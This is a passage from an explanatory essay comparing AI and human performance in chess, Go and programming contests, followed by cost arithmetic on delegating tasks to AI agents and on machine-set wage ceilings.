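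Deep Blue was a one-off machine the size of two large cupboards. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so most of the gain came from better software.

The present gap is easiest to see in Elo ratings, the points system that chess uses to predict results. If an opponent's rating is higher by *D* points, a player should expect this share of the available points:

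expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years, has a rating of about 2,840, and the best engines are above 3,600. With *D* at 800, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/101 per game, or about two draws and 99 losses in 101 games. This figure is rough because engines get their ratings by playing other engines, so the two scales don't line up exactly.

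### Go

Go took longer because a player has around 250 legal moves on a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, and a program can't search far ahead through that many. In 2008 the best programs were about as good as ordinary club players and needed a large head start to challenge a professional. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned to judge positions from records of human games and then from millions of games against itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the century's greatest players, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

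Human play then improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own preferred move. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for more than sixty years, then rose soon after Lee's defeat. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were better than earlier ones.

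Professionals improved more in a few years than in the previous six decades, which counts against a strict reading of the John Henry argument's second line, that people change slowly. But they improved by studying the programs, which were improving too, and the gap stayed far too wide for a professional to win an ordinary game.

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. He had worked with researchers who in 2022 trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. Their program found that KataGo misjudged the danger when an opponent slowly built a ring of stones around one of its groups, and Pelrine learned the method. Because people needed a machine to find the flaw, the games are weak evidence of human skill at Go, but they show that a system can beat every champion and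 still make a gross error.

### Programming

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests and invites its highest-ranked competitors to annual finals in Tokyo. In the algorithm division, a competitor's program must compute the exact answer within a time limit. The heuristic division uses problems whose best possible answer nobody can compute, such as planning the shortest routes for a fleet of vans, so competitors keep improving an approximate answer until time runs out.

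On 16 July 2025, twelve invited programmers and an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic final of AtCoder's World Tour Finals. They had ten hours to work on one problem, steering robots across a grid with as few commands as possible. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) let competitors resubmit every five minutes without penalty, and the organisers decided the final ranking on test inputs not used during the contest. The model led for much of the day, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI, overtook it and won by 1,812,272,558,909 points to 1,654,675,725,406. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at about 9.5%.

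After the contest, Dębiak wrote, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". He also said that he had slept perhaps ten hours in three days and was barely alive, according to Galka Reczko's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)'* (2025). Slashdot's *Exhausted Man Defeats AI Model In World Coding Championship* (2025) relayed an Ars Technica article that compared him with John Henry. Unlike John Henry, Dębiak survived his victory, which lasted about a year.

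The first sign of the change came on 14 December, when an AI agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 human entrants. The company had been entering the agent in these contests, and in May 2025 it had placed 21st among about 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The four-hour problem in December was to decide what to upgrade, and in what order, in a factory of machines that make apples and machines that build those machines. The agent called two commercial language models 4,773 times, about twenty times a minute, and the run cost around $1,300.

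Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be too hard for language models because it seemed to require insight gained by experimenting. According to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, he thought that people had still reasoned more accurately about one part of the problem, and that the agent had won because it could try so much. This was the agent's first win in many attempts, and its rating over all its contests put it 66th among active users.

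OpenAI's systems won both divisions at the 2026 finals. Contestants had two days for the heuristic problem, and the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The organisers had chosen a problem they thought would suit people, but Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won easily. It also reports that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

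In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, which add up to 8,300, so the system solved all five. No human solved the third or fifth problem, so tour1st must have solved the other three.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at each of the two hardest problems after two hours, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. It had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, said that six months earlier his team could not have solved most of the problems. OpenAI sponsored the event in both years, which is a reason for caution,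 but AtCoder set the problems and the scoring was automatic.

AtCoder offered a 600,000 yen Humanity Prevails Award to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. Nobody claimed it, and the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students work alone on six problems over two five-hour days. In 2024 an OpenAI system did better than 49% of the contestants. In 2025 another OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 contestants. In 2026 a different group's system became the first to outscore every contestant. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student and the 361.12 needed for a gold medal.

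The system ran during the contest, before the problems became public, with the students' time limits, no internet and the same maximum of 50 submissions per problem. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it. A more general version, run five times on the same problems afterwards, averaged 521.72, and its lowest score, 495.0, was just below the best student's. So the system would usually beat the best student in the world, but not every time.

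### From average to champion

Volokh's test compares a machine with average performers, so a machine passes it some time before it can beat a champion. The length of that gap depends on which performers are averaged, because a typical amateur who enters contests is much weaker than a typical professional or olympiad contestant.

| | Matched a typical amateur | Matched a typical elite competitor | Beat the best | Time from amateur level | Time from elite level |
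|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967 | 1988 | 1997 | 30 years | 9 years |
| Go | about 2008 | 2015 | 2017 | about 9 years | under 2 years |
| Programming | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | about 4 years | about 2 years |

The chess dates start with 1967, when Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, earned roughly a club player's rating in human tournaments, and 1988, when Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play. The Go dates are 2015, when Fan Hui lost, and 2017, when Ke Jie lost. Counting Lee Sedol as the champion would move the end date back to 2016 and cut the time from elite level to beating the champion to five months. The programming dates are 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the median in simulated online contests, 2024, the year of the middling olympiad result, and 2026, when the best human competitors lost.

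The time machines take to get from amateur level to the top of a field has shrunk from thirty years to about four. The time from elite level has not fallen steadily, and three fields with loosely matched starting points can't support a forecast for a fourth. They do give reason to doubt the common advice that people whom a machine has matched should simply get better. Reaching the top of one of these fields usually takes a decade or so of practice, but a student who was average at the 2024 olympiad would have had two years to get there ahead of the machines.

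### What contests measure badly

A computer can score an answer to a contest problem in seconds, which helps AI systems both in training and during the contest. Developers can train a system on thousands of problems because a program can check every answer, and Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems. During the olympiad, their system wrote up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next batch. After four such rounds, it wrote 1,000 more and submitted a final ten.

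The system needed repeated, scored submissions to reach gold. Ficek and colleagues tested the general version of the same model on the 2025 olympiad problems, where a gold medal took 438.3 points. A single attempt at each problem earned 304 points, one round of ten submissions raised that to about 344, and five rounds raised it to 502. Few clients will mark fifty drafts in an afternoon, and many can't say what they want until they have seen a draft they dislike.

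In ordinary programming, somebody also has to find out what the problem is, fit the solution into code that other people wrote years ago, and answer for it when it fails. AtCoder awards no points for any of this. Contests are also short, but the 2026 heuristic final is evidence against the idea that longer problems favour people. It lasted two days instead of ten hours, and the human finalists did worse than in 2025.

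Contest rules rarely limit what each side may spend. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 specialised processors at once and say that they did not compare the two sides on equal resources. Over ten hours that is at most 7,600 processor-hours, which would cost about $30,000 at an illustrative $4 an hour. Sakana spent $1,300 on four hours of work that a contractor charging $100 an hour would have done for $400, though probably not as well. A machine can therefore win a contest at a price no employer would pay for the same work, so estimating what AI costs in ordinary work requires separate evidence. However, the price of a winning performance tends to fall quickly, as it had by the time of the chess-playing phone, twelve years after Deep Blue.

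### The John Henry effect

People also perform differently when they know someone is comparing them with a rival. In experiments, this is called the John Henry effect, in which people in a comparison group, who are supposed to carry on as usual, try harder and so hide the benefit of whatever the researchers are testing.

Gary Saretsky, an education researcher, introduced the term "John Henry effect" in a 1972 article about an American school experiment. In the 1970–71 school year, the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, hired six private firms to teach reading and mathematics to poor children who were behind in both, and paid them according to how far test scores rose. The experiment covered about 27,000 children, including a comparison group in other schools in the same districts. The firms did not do significantly better than the ordinary schools. Saretsky suspected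 that the teachers in the comparison schools had not been teaching as they usually did. In *The John Henry Effect* (1975), he proposed more generally that people may perform atypically when an innovation seems to threaten their jobs, pay or status.

The school experiment is weak evidence for Saretsky's idea. Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* that nobody had monitored the comparison schools. Some of these schools had made extraordinarily large gains, which fits his idea, but others had made extraordinarily small ones. Lessons differed in length, and most of the groups did not match in earlier achievement or in race and family income, so a surprising gain could have come from anxious teachers or from bad matching. People in a comparison group may also lose heart and try less, as a post on the World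 Bank's Development Impact blog points out.

In a public match against a machine, with prize money and a livestream, extra effort is much more likely than despair. Dębiak's ten hours of sleep in three days is about as clear a case as one could want, and nobody could work like that for a year. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a programmer gets 9.5% more done per hour than a machine on the day of a contest, but can sustain only 60% of that pace in normal work. Over a year the programmer's hourly output is then about a third lower than the machine's. If the programmer works 1,760 hours and the machine runs for 8,000, the machine produces about seven times as much. (An employer with only one person's worth of work to do gains nothing from the extra hours.)

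The same bias affects comparisons meant to be fairer than a championship. If a company asks its translators to compete with a program for a week, and they know their jobs depend on the result, the company will measure their best week. A manager would get a better measure of their normal output from work they finished before anyone mentioned a test.

### Losing the contest and keeping the job

People kept playing and watching chess after 1997. The two players in the 2024 world title match shared a prize fund of $2.5 million, although a free phone app could have beaten either of them. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, has more than 200 million registered accounts, and some strong players earn more from streaming their games than they could from tournaments. Engines have helped keep chess popular. Commentators use them to show audiences who is winning, and a teenager who lives far from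 any chess club can now study with a stronger opponent than any Soviet champion had.

Professional Go also survived, but Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave AI as a reason. He said that even if he became the best player, he would face an entity that nobody could defeat. Tournaments still paid people to play people, so his income didn't depend on beating AlphaGo. But he lost much of his reason for playing, which employment figures don't measure.

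These professions survived because spectators pay to watch two people struggle under pressure. A perfect game between two engines draws a far smaller audience. Organisers also keep machines out by searching players for hidden devices and banning those who use them, because the event is pointless if a machine chose the moves. Competitive programming could continue in the same way, with AI barred from the human division.

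Most customers for mental work buy the result. Someone who needs a contract translated by Friday wants an accurate translation and will rarely pay extra because a person worked hard on it. A machine that does such work better and more cheaply directly threatens the worker's pay, as the power loom threatened the hand weaver's. Even in chess, people have lost the work where only the answer matters. An amateur who wants to know whether a position is winning uses a free engine instead of asking a grandmaster.

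Customers also want a particular person in some work outside sport, such as live music, some kinds of teaching and perhaps psychotherapy. But chess is a small example to generalise from. Only a few players live on prize money, and many professionals depend on giving lessons, which software can also give. Audiences concentrate on the most famous players, so the fact that a few champions are still well paid is weak evidence about how the hundredth-best player makes a living, and weaker evidence about an average translator or programmer.

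## Is AI already cheaper than a person for the same work?

AI is already cheaper than a person for many tasks that take a few hours and are quick to check. A person is often still better value for whole projects and for work where a hidden mistake is expensive. The price of running the AI system seldom decides which is cheaper, because an employer usually spends more on checking its work and redoing what it got wrong.

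Part of the employer's bill is the inference cost, which is what it costs to run an AI model on a piece of work after its developer has trained it. Developers mostly charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, so:

cost of a run = number of tokens × price per token

Since 2023, the price of AI at any given level of ability has fallen quickly, but the newest systems have used far more tokens on the hardest tasks.

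### The same ability gets cheaper

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how fast the cost of AI is falling, using five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

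At that pace, a machine that starts out a hundred times as expensive as a person becomes cheaper in about 21 months. If its cost only halved each year, that would take 6.6 years.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls more slowly as time passes. Roodman and Bye estimate that it drops 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, which is still nearly fivefold a year. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind these figures, finds no comparable fall in the history of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing.

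Unlike most paid work, though, benchmark questions have definite answers. Nils Lehr also objected, in a comment on the Epoch article, that part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to customers, because investors have covered AI companies' losses. That is a fair worry about the level of prices but a weaker objection to the trend, since a subsidy would have to grow enormously every year to explain a 13-fold fall.

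Other ways of measuring give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, because sellers tend to release a better model instead of cutting the price of the old one. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by about half each year. This estimate covers the whole market, whereas Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach a score, which is what a careful buyer would use. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. The annual rate changed by two-thirds when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

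Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Of Zhu's findings, this one fits the John Henry argument least well. Token prices fell, but the number of tokens per task rose faster. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor. But the new model used a third as many tokens on programming tasks, so each task cost about the same, with slightly better results. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A customer who needs the same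 standard of work as last quarter can therefore pay much less, though one who always buys the best model may never see a smaller bill.

### The hardest tasks use more compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has found for years that the best agents complete longer and longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what this progress cost. He points out that over about seven years the models grew roughly 4,000-fold in size and came to use about 100,000 times as many tokens on each task.

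Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. If a task that takes a person two hours costs $20 in tokens, the agent costs $10 an hour. He took the costs from a METR chart of spending against task length. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at any task length. Agents were cheapest on tasks well within their range, at 40 cents to $40 an hour, and became much more expensive near their limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Another OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on tasks at its time horizon, half of which it failed.

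He concluded, with moderate confidence, that hourly costs were rising exponentially, so METR's trend would rise faster than what employers could afford. He compared the record-setting agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what engineers can build but are impractical for everyday use.

Ord's arithmetic overstates the hourly cost of an agent, because the chart shows a spending limit for each task and an agent often finishes well below it. Raising the limit also lets the agent complete a few very long tasks, which lengthens its time horizon, so Ord in effect divides the budget for a four-hour task by a much shorter time. At public prices, the tokens METR counted in GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. For recent models in early 2026, successful runs near the time horizon cost around 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen from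 one model to the next. Counting only successful runs partly favours the agents, because they are more likely to succeed on the easier tasks of any given length. Ord warned that the chart's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on an older, more expensive model.

The token counts are better evidence than the budgets, so cost probably didn't limit agents on METR's tasks. But if Ord's worst figure were right, an agent at its limit would cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for the engineer. The agent would then become cheaper after five months at Epoch AI's average rate of decline, or after about a year and a half at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate. If the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, the agent would never become cheaper.

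Some companies spend more on AI than on people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said his team's compute costs far more than its employees. By April, Uber's engineers had reportedly used up the company's AI budget for all of 2026. These bills don't show that AI costs more than a person for the same work. An engineer who runs six agents overnight is buying work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and some of it is waste.

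### What investment in compute buys

In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. Companies use this computing power to train better models, answer customers and let models work longer on each problem. Letting models work longer has mattered a great deal since 2024. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

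*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on a paper about the long-run economics of AI, attributes the growth in compute behind language models between 2014 and 2023 to three sources. The largest was more spending on chips. Better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, and more efficient chips contributed a factor of 45.

They take this as a reason for doubt. Spending can't multiply at that rate for long, and the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year around 2000 but by only 8% a year a decade later. If algorithms and chips both stopped improving, any increase in compute would raise costs proportionally, and some tasks that a machine could do would remain cheaper for people to do.

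One of their examples is now out of date. In October 2025 they noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, was 16%, against 62% for an average person, even though developers had raised spending per puzzle more than a thousandfold. Within about four months a Google model had scored over 80%. Their general point that progress on a task may be expensive still holds, but a task may stop looking prohibitively expensive within a year.

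The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the dollar value of usage had recently been doubling about every month.

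OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so these sums overstate its costs. Its researchers seem to think the agents are worth a lot. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them, though nobody had to make that trade. Running time also doesn't measure useful work, and some OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and sloppy output.

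### When delegating pays

Whether to hand a task to an AI agent depends on five quantities. Let *a* be the cost of running the agent, *r* the hours a person needs to review the result, *w* that person's hourly wage, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, and *H* the cost of having a person do the whole task. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch, so on average delegating costs:

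*a* + *rw* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Doing it by hand costs *H*. Delegating is therefore cheaper when:

*a* + *rw* < *pH*

The left side is what the employer spends on every attempt, and the right side is the human work that the agent saves on average.

Suppose a task takes four hours for someone who earns $60 an hour, so *H* is $240. If the agent's run costs $10 and half an hour of review costs $30, each attempt costs $40, and the agent has to succeed at least one time in six to break even. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in March 2026, and 46% in October. At the March rate, delegating costs $40 plus 77% of $240, or about $225 on average, which saves $15. At the October rate, it costs about $170 and saves $70.

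The success rate doubled, but the saving more than quadrupled because the $40 cost stayed the same. Results vary a good deal with task length. The table keeps the $60 wage and $40 cost for two-hour and four-hour tasks. For an eight-hour task, it doubles the run cost and the review, and uses OpenAI's estimated success rates for tasks of four to eight hours, which were 13% in March and 35% in October.

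| Time a person would need | Cost of run and review | Saving at March rate | Saving at October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $40 | −$12 | $15 |
| 4 hours | $40 | $15 | $70 |
| 8 hours | $80 | −$18 | $88 |

On these assumptions, an employer would have lost money by delegating the shortest or longest of these tasks to AI in March, but by October would have gained by delegating any of them.

The run cost matters least where wages are high. Dividing both sides of the condition by *H* shows that *p* must exceed the review time as a share of the task's length, plus the run cost as a share of *H*. For someone who earns $300 an hour, the $10 run cost is negligible, and the agent needs to succeed only about 13% of the time. For someone who earns $15 an hour, the agent has to succeed about 29% of the time.

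OpenAI's percentages measure success on the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not on research in general. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have chosen differently in October, so the rise may reflect better delegation as well as better agents. An employer can still use the 46% figure, since choosing suitable tasks is part of using an agent well, but it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody would have thought of delegating. Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. On a four-hour task at the same costs, an agent would save about $150 at the first rate and $20 at the second.

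The formula may underestimate the agent's savings because it treats every failure as worthless. In an earlier OpenAI report, according to The Rundown AI, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If half of the October failures needed only an hour of help instead of a fresh start, the saving on the four-hour task would rise from about $70 to about $119. An employer can also rerun the agent until it succeeds. If each attempt were independent, this would cost $87 on average ($40 divided by 0.46) and save $153, but an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

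### When the reviewer misses errors

All of this assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. Suppose instead that a bad result gets past the reviewer a fraction *m* of the time, and then causes a loss *L*. Delegating now costs:

*a* + *rw* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*H* + *mL*]

Suppose the reviewer in the four-hour example misses one bad result in ten, and each miss costs $2,000, perhaps because a faulty calculation goes to a client. At October's success rate, delegating then costs about $265, which is $25 more than doing the task by hand. Delegating saves money only if a missed error costs less than about $1,540. At March's lower success rate, the same reviewer lets more errors through, and the employer would lose $120.

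Extra review time helps only up to a point. Reviewing for an hour instead of half an hour adds $30 to the cost of every attempt, including the good ones, and checking a page of plausible work line by line may take nearly as long as it would take a person to write it.

Comparisons often leave out human error. If the worker makes the same $2,000 error on one task in twenty, doing the task by hand costs $340 once those errors are counted. Delegating it, with the worker redoing the failures the reviewer catches, costs about $313, so the agent is cheaper again. Which option is cheaper can therefore depend on error rates that few employers have measured, for their staff or for the software.

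### Tests on paid work

A benchmark score is useful in the formula only if the test resembles the work. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a larger test similar to Volokh's blind one. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of fourteen years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, including legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing plans. For each task, a model and a professional both produced a result, and experts from the same occupation compared the two without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about 39%.

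OpenAI also compared costs. A professional took nearly seven hours per task on average, at a cost of $361, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, making it 474 times cheaper. But reviewing a result took an expert 109 minutes, or $86. Including the review and the professional's time to redo the 61% of results that fell short, delegating to GPT-5 cost about $307 per task, or 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do all the work.

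Models improved quickly on this test, and by March 2026 GPT-5.4 equalled or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons. With the same review and wage costs, delegating would cost about $150, well under half the professional's price. Even if the newer model cost $10 a task to run, the result would hardly change. But GDPval gives the model a complete brief and the files it needs, while a professional often spends much of the seven hours finding out what the client wants.

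The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including video editing, architectural plans and small games. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than eleven hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects and would have earned about $1,700 of the nearly $144,000 available. With that pass rate, trying an agent first on a typical $200 project would save an average of $5, less than it would cost to have someone check the work. The agents often delivered incomplete files or poor-quality work.

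Those agents are more than a year old, and the best agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so the 2.5% reflects only what agents could do at the time. Models still often fail recent tests with harder standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six leading models some of Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on high-value professional work such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12% at publication.

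Kan and his colleagues chose their fields deliberately, because they think tests like GDPval are wrong to pick occupations by their share of the economy when companies will pay for the best models only where the work is valuable enough. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that many tasks already can't justify the price of the most expensive model. Their test suits an investor who wants to know where AI revenue will come from. GDPval's ordinary tasks, and the price of the cheaper models that can do them well enough, are more relevant to an average office worker.

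METR's measurements connect task length to the formula most directly. METR times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, has an agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and faster since. In February 2026 it estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of uncertainty from 6 to 98 hours. The range was that wide because the collection had too few tasks long enough to test the model.

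At the time horizon, *p* is one half, so delegating saves money if running the agent and reviewing its work costs less than half of what the person would cost. A 14-hour programming task easily meets this condition if the reviewer can rely on automatic checks. METR's own review costs almost nothing because it can score its tasks automatically. The people METR times are also usually new to the code. An employee who has worked on it for years would take less time, so *H* would be smaller than METR's figures imply.

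### Paying for the last few errors

A 2024 study led by Maja Svanberg at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined when companies would save money by automating work with computer vision, which is software that recognises things in images. It found that American companies would profit from automating only 23% of visual work, measured by the wages paid for it. For example, a small bakery might have five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save at most $14,400 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

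Thompson and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on that study, cite it as evidence that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But that is true of only some tasks. In the study's projection, at that rate, machines would be cheaper for half of the vision tasks by 2026, and people would still be cheaper for some in 2042. The study counted what companies would spend to build and train their own systems. A baker can now send a photograph to a general-purpose model for less than a cent, though someone still has to take the picture and act on the answer.

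In March 2026 the MIT group studied how much of a task to automate, rather than whether to give the whole task to a person or a machine. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) note that an AI model gets more accurate with more data and compute, but each gain costs more than the last. In their analysis, a company keeps paying for accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, and people handle whatever the model leaves uncertain.

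An invented example shows why the company often stops halfway. Suppose that people do a task for $100,000 a year:

| Accuracy of the model | Annual cost of the model | Labour saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 95% | $30,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| 99%, so no checker needed | $120,000 | $100,000 | −$20,000 |

The company chooses the 90% model and keeps people for 40% of the work, even though it could replace them entirely.

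Li and colleagues estimate how much labour software of a given accuracy saves by using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, or yes-or-no questions. An inspector sorting a part into one of eight equally likely categories faces three bits of uncertainty. If software narrows the choice to two categories, one bit remains. Decision time rises roughly in proportion to uncertainty, so the inspector saves about two-thirds of the deciding time. The group applied this method to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using accuracy requirements from a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. They estimate that a company acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation.

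The share rises sharply when many companies use one system. No single bakery would buy a $1 million vision system, but seventy bakeries each saving $14,400 a year would together cover its price in one year. Language models are already shared this way, since one developer sells the same model to millions of customers. Li and colleagues find that companies adopting a shared system usually automate most of the task and leave a small part to people.

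They argue that partial automation will often last rather than lead to full automation. Whether it lasts depends on how fast the price of high accuracy falls. If all the costs in the invented example halve each year, the 99% model becomes the best choice after two years, and the company stops paying people for the task. At Epoch AI's 13-fold rate, this takes less than a year. People would keep their share for longer if the last few errors stayed expensive to eliminate while everything else got cheaper. That is plausible for unusual cases, which seldom appear in training data and are mostly missing from benchmarks.

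## Why might wages fall to the cost of the machine?

An employer who cares only about the result has no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, so the machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage. Economists who model advanced AI mostly expect people to find some kind of work at wages below that ceiling, so they debate how low it could fall and whose wages it would limit. If it fell low enough, people could have jobs that don't pay enough to live on.

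### The ceiling on one task

For a single task, the calculation is short:

wage ceiling = compute needed to replace an hour of work × price of compute

This leaves out checking the machine's work and redoing its failures, which often cost an employer more than the compute does.

AI companies rent much of their compute as hours on the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Suppose that ten of these chips, running for an hour, do what a worker does in an hour. The ceiling is then $27.40. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, the ceiling falls with it:

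| Year | Price of one chip for an hour | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.74 | $27.40 |
| 1 | $1.92 | $19.18 |
| 2 | $1.34 | $13.43 |
| 3 | $0.94 | $9.40 |
| 4 | $0.66 | $6.58 |
| 5 | $0.46 | $4.61 |

In the fourth year the ceiling drops below $7.25, the American federal minimum wage since 2009. From then on, it would not make financial sense for employers covered by that law to hire a person for this task.

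The number of chips matters more than the price of each. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. The example uses ten H100s because together they perform about 10^16. At the top of the range, the job would take a thousand chips, the wage ceiling would start at $2,740 an hour, and the price would have to fall by 30% a year for thirteen years to bring it down to $27.40. But a machine need not work the way a brain does, and AI already does many tasks with far less compute than either end of that range.

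A fall of 30% a year is plausible but not assured. Ordinary microprocessors got cheaper at about that rate from 2004 to 2008, according to figures reproduced by Thompson and colleagues, but progress then slowed to 8% a year. At that slower rate, the ceiling would still be about $18 after five years. Rents can also rise with demand. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) records that one rental marketplace raised its rate for a cheaper Nvidia chip from 88 to 97 cents an hour in September. Better software lowers the ceiling by cutting the number of chips a task needs. If that number halved every year while the price fell by 30% a year, the ceiling would be 14 cents after five years.

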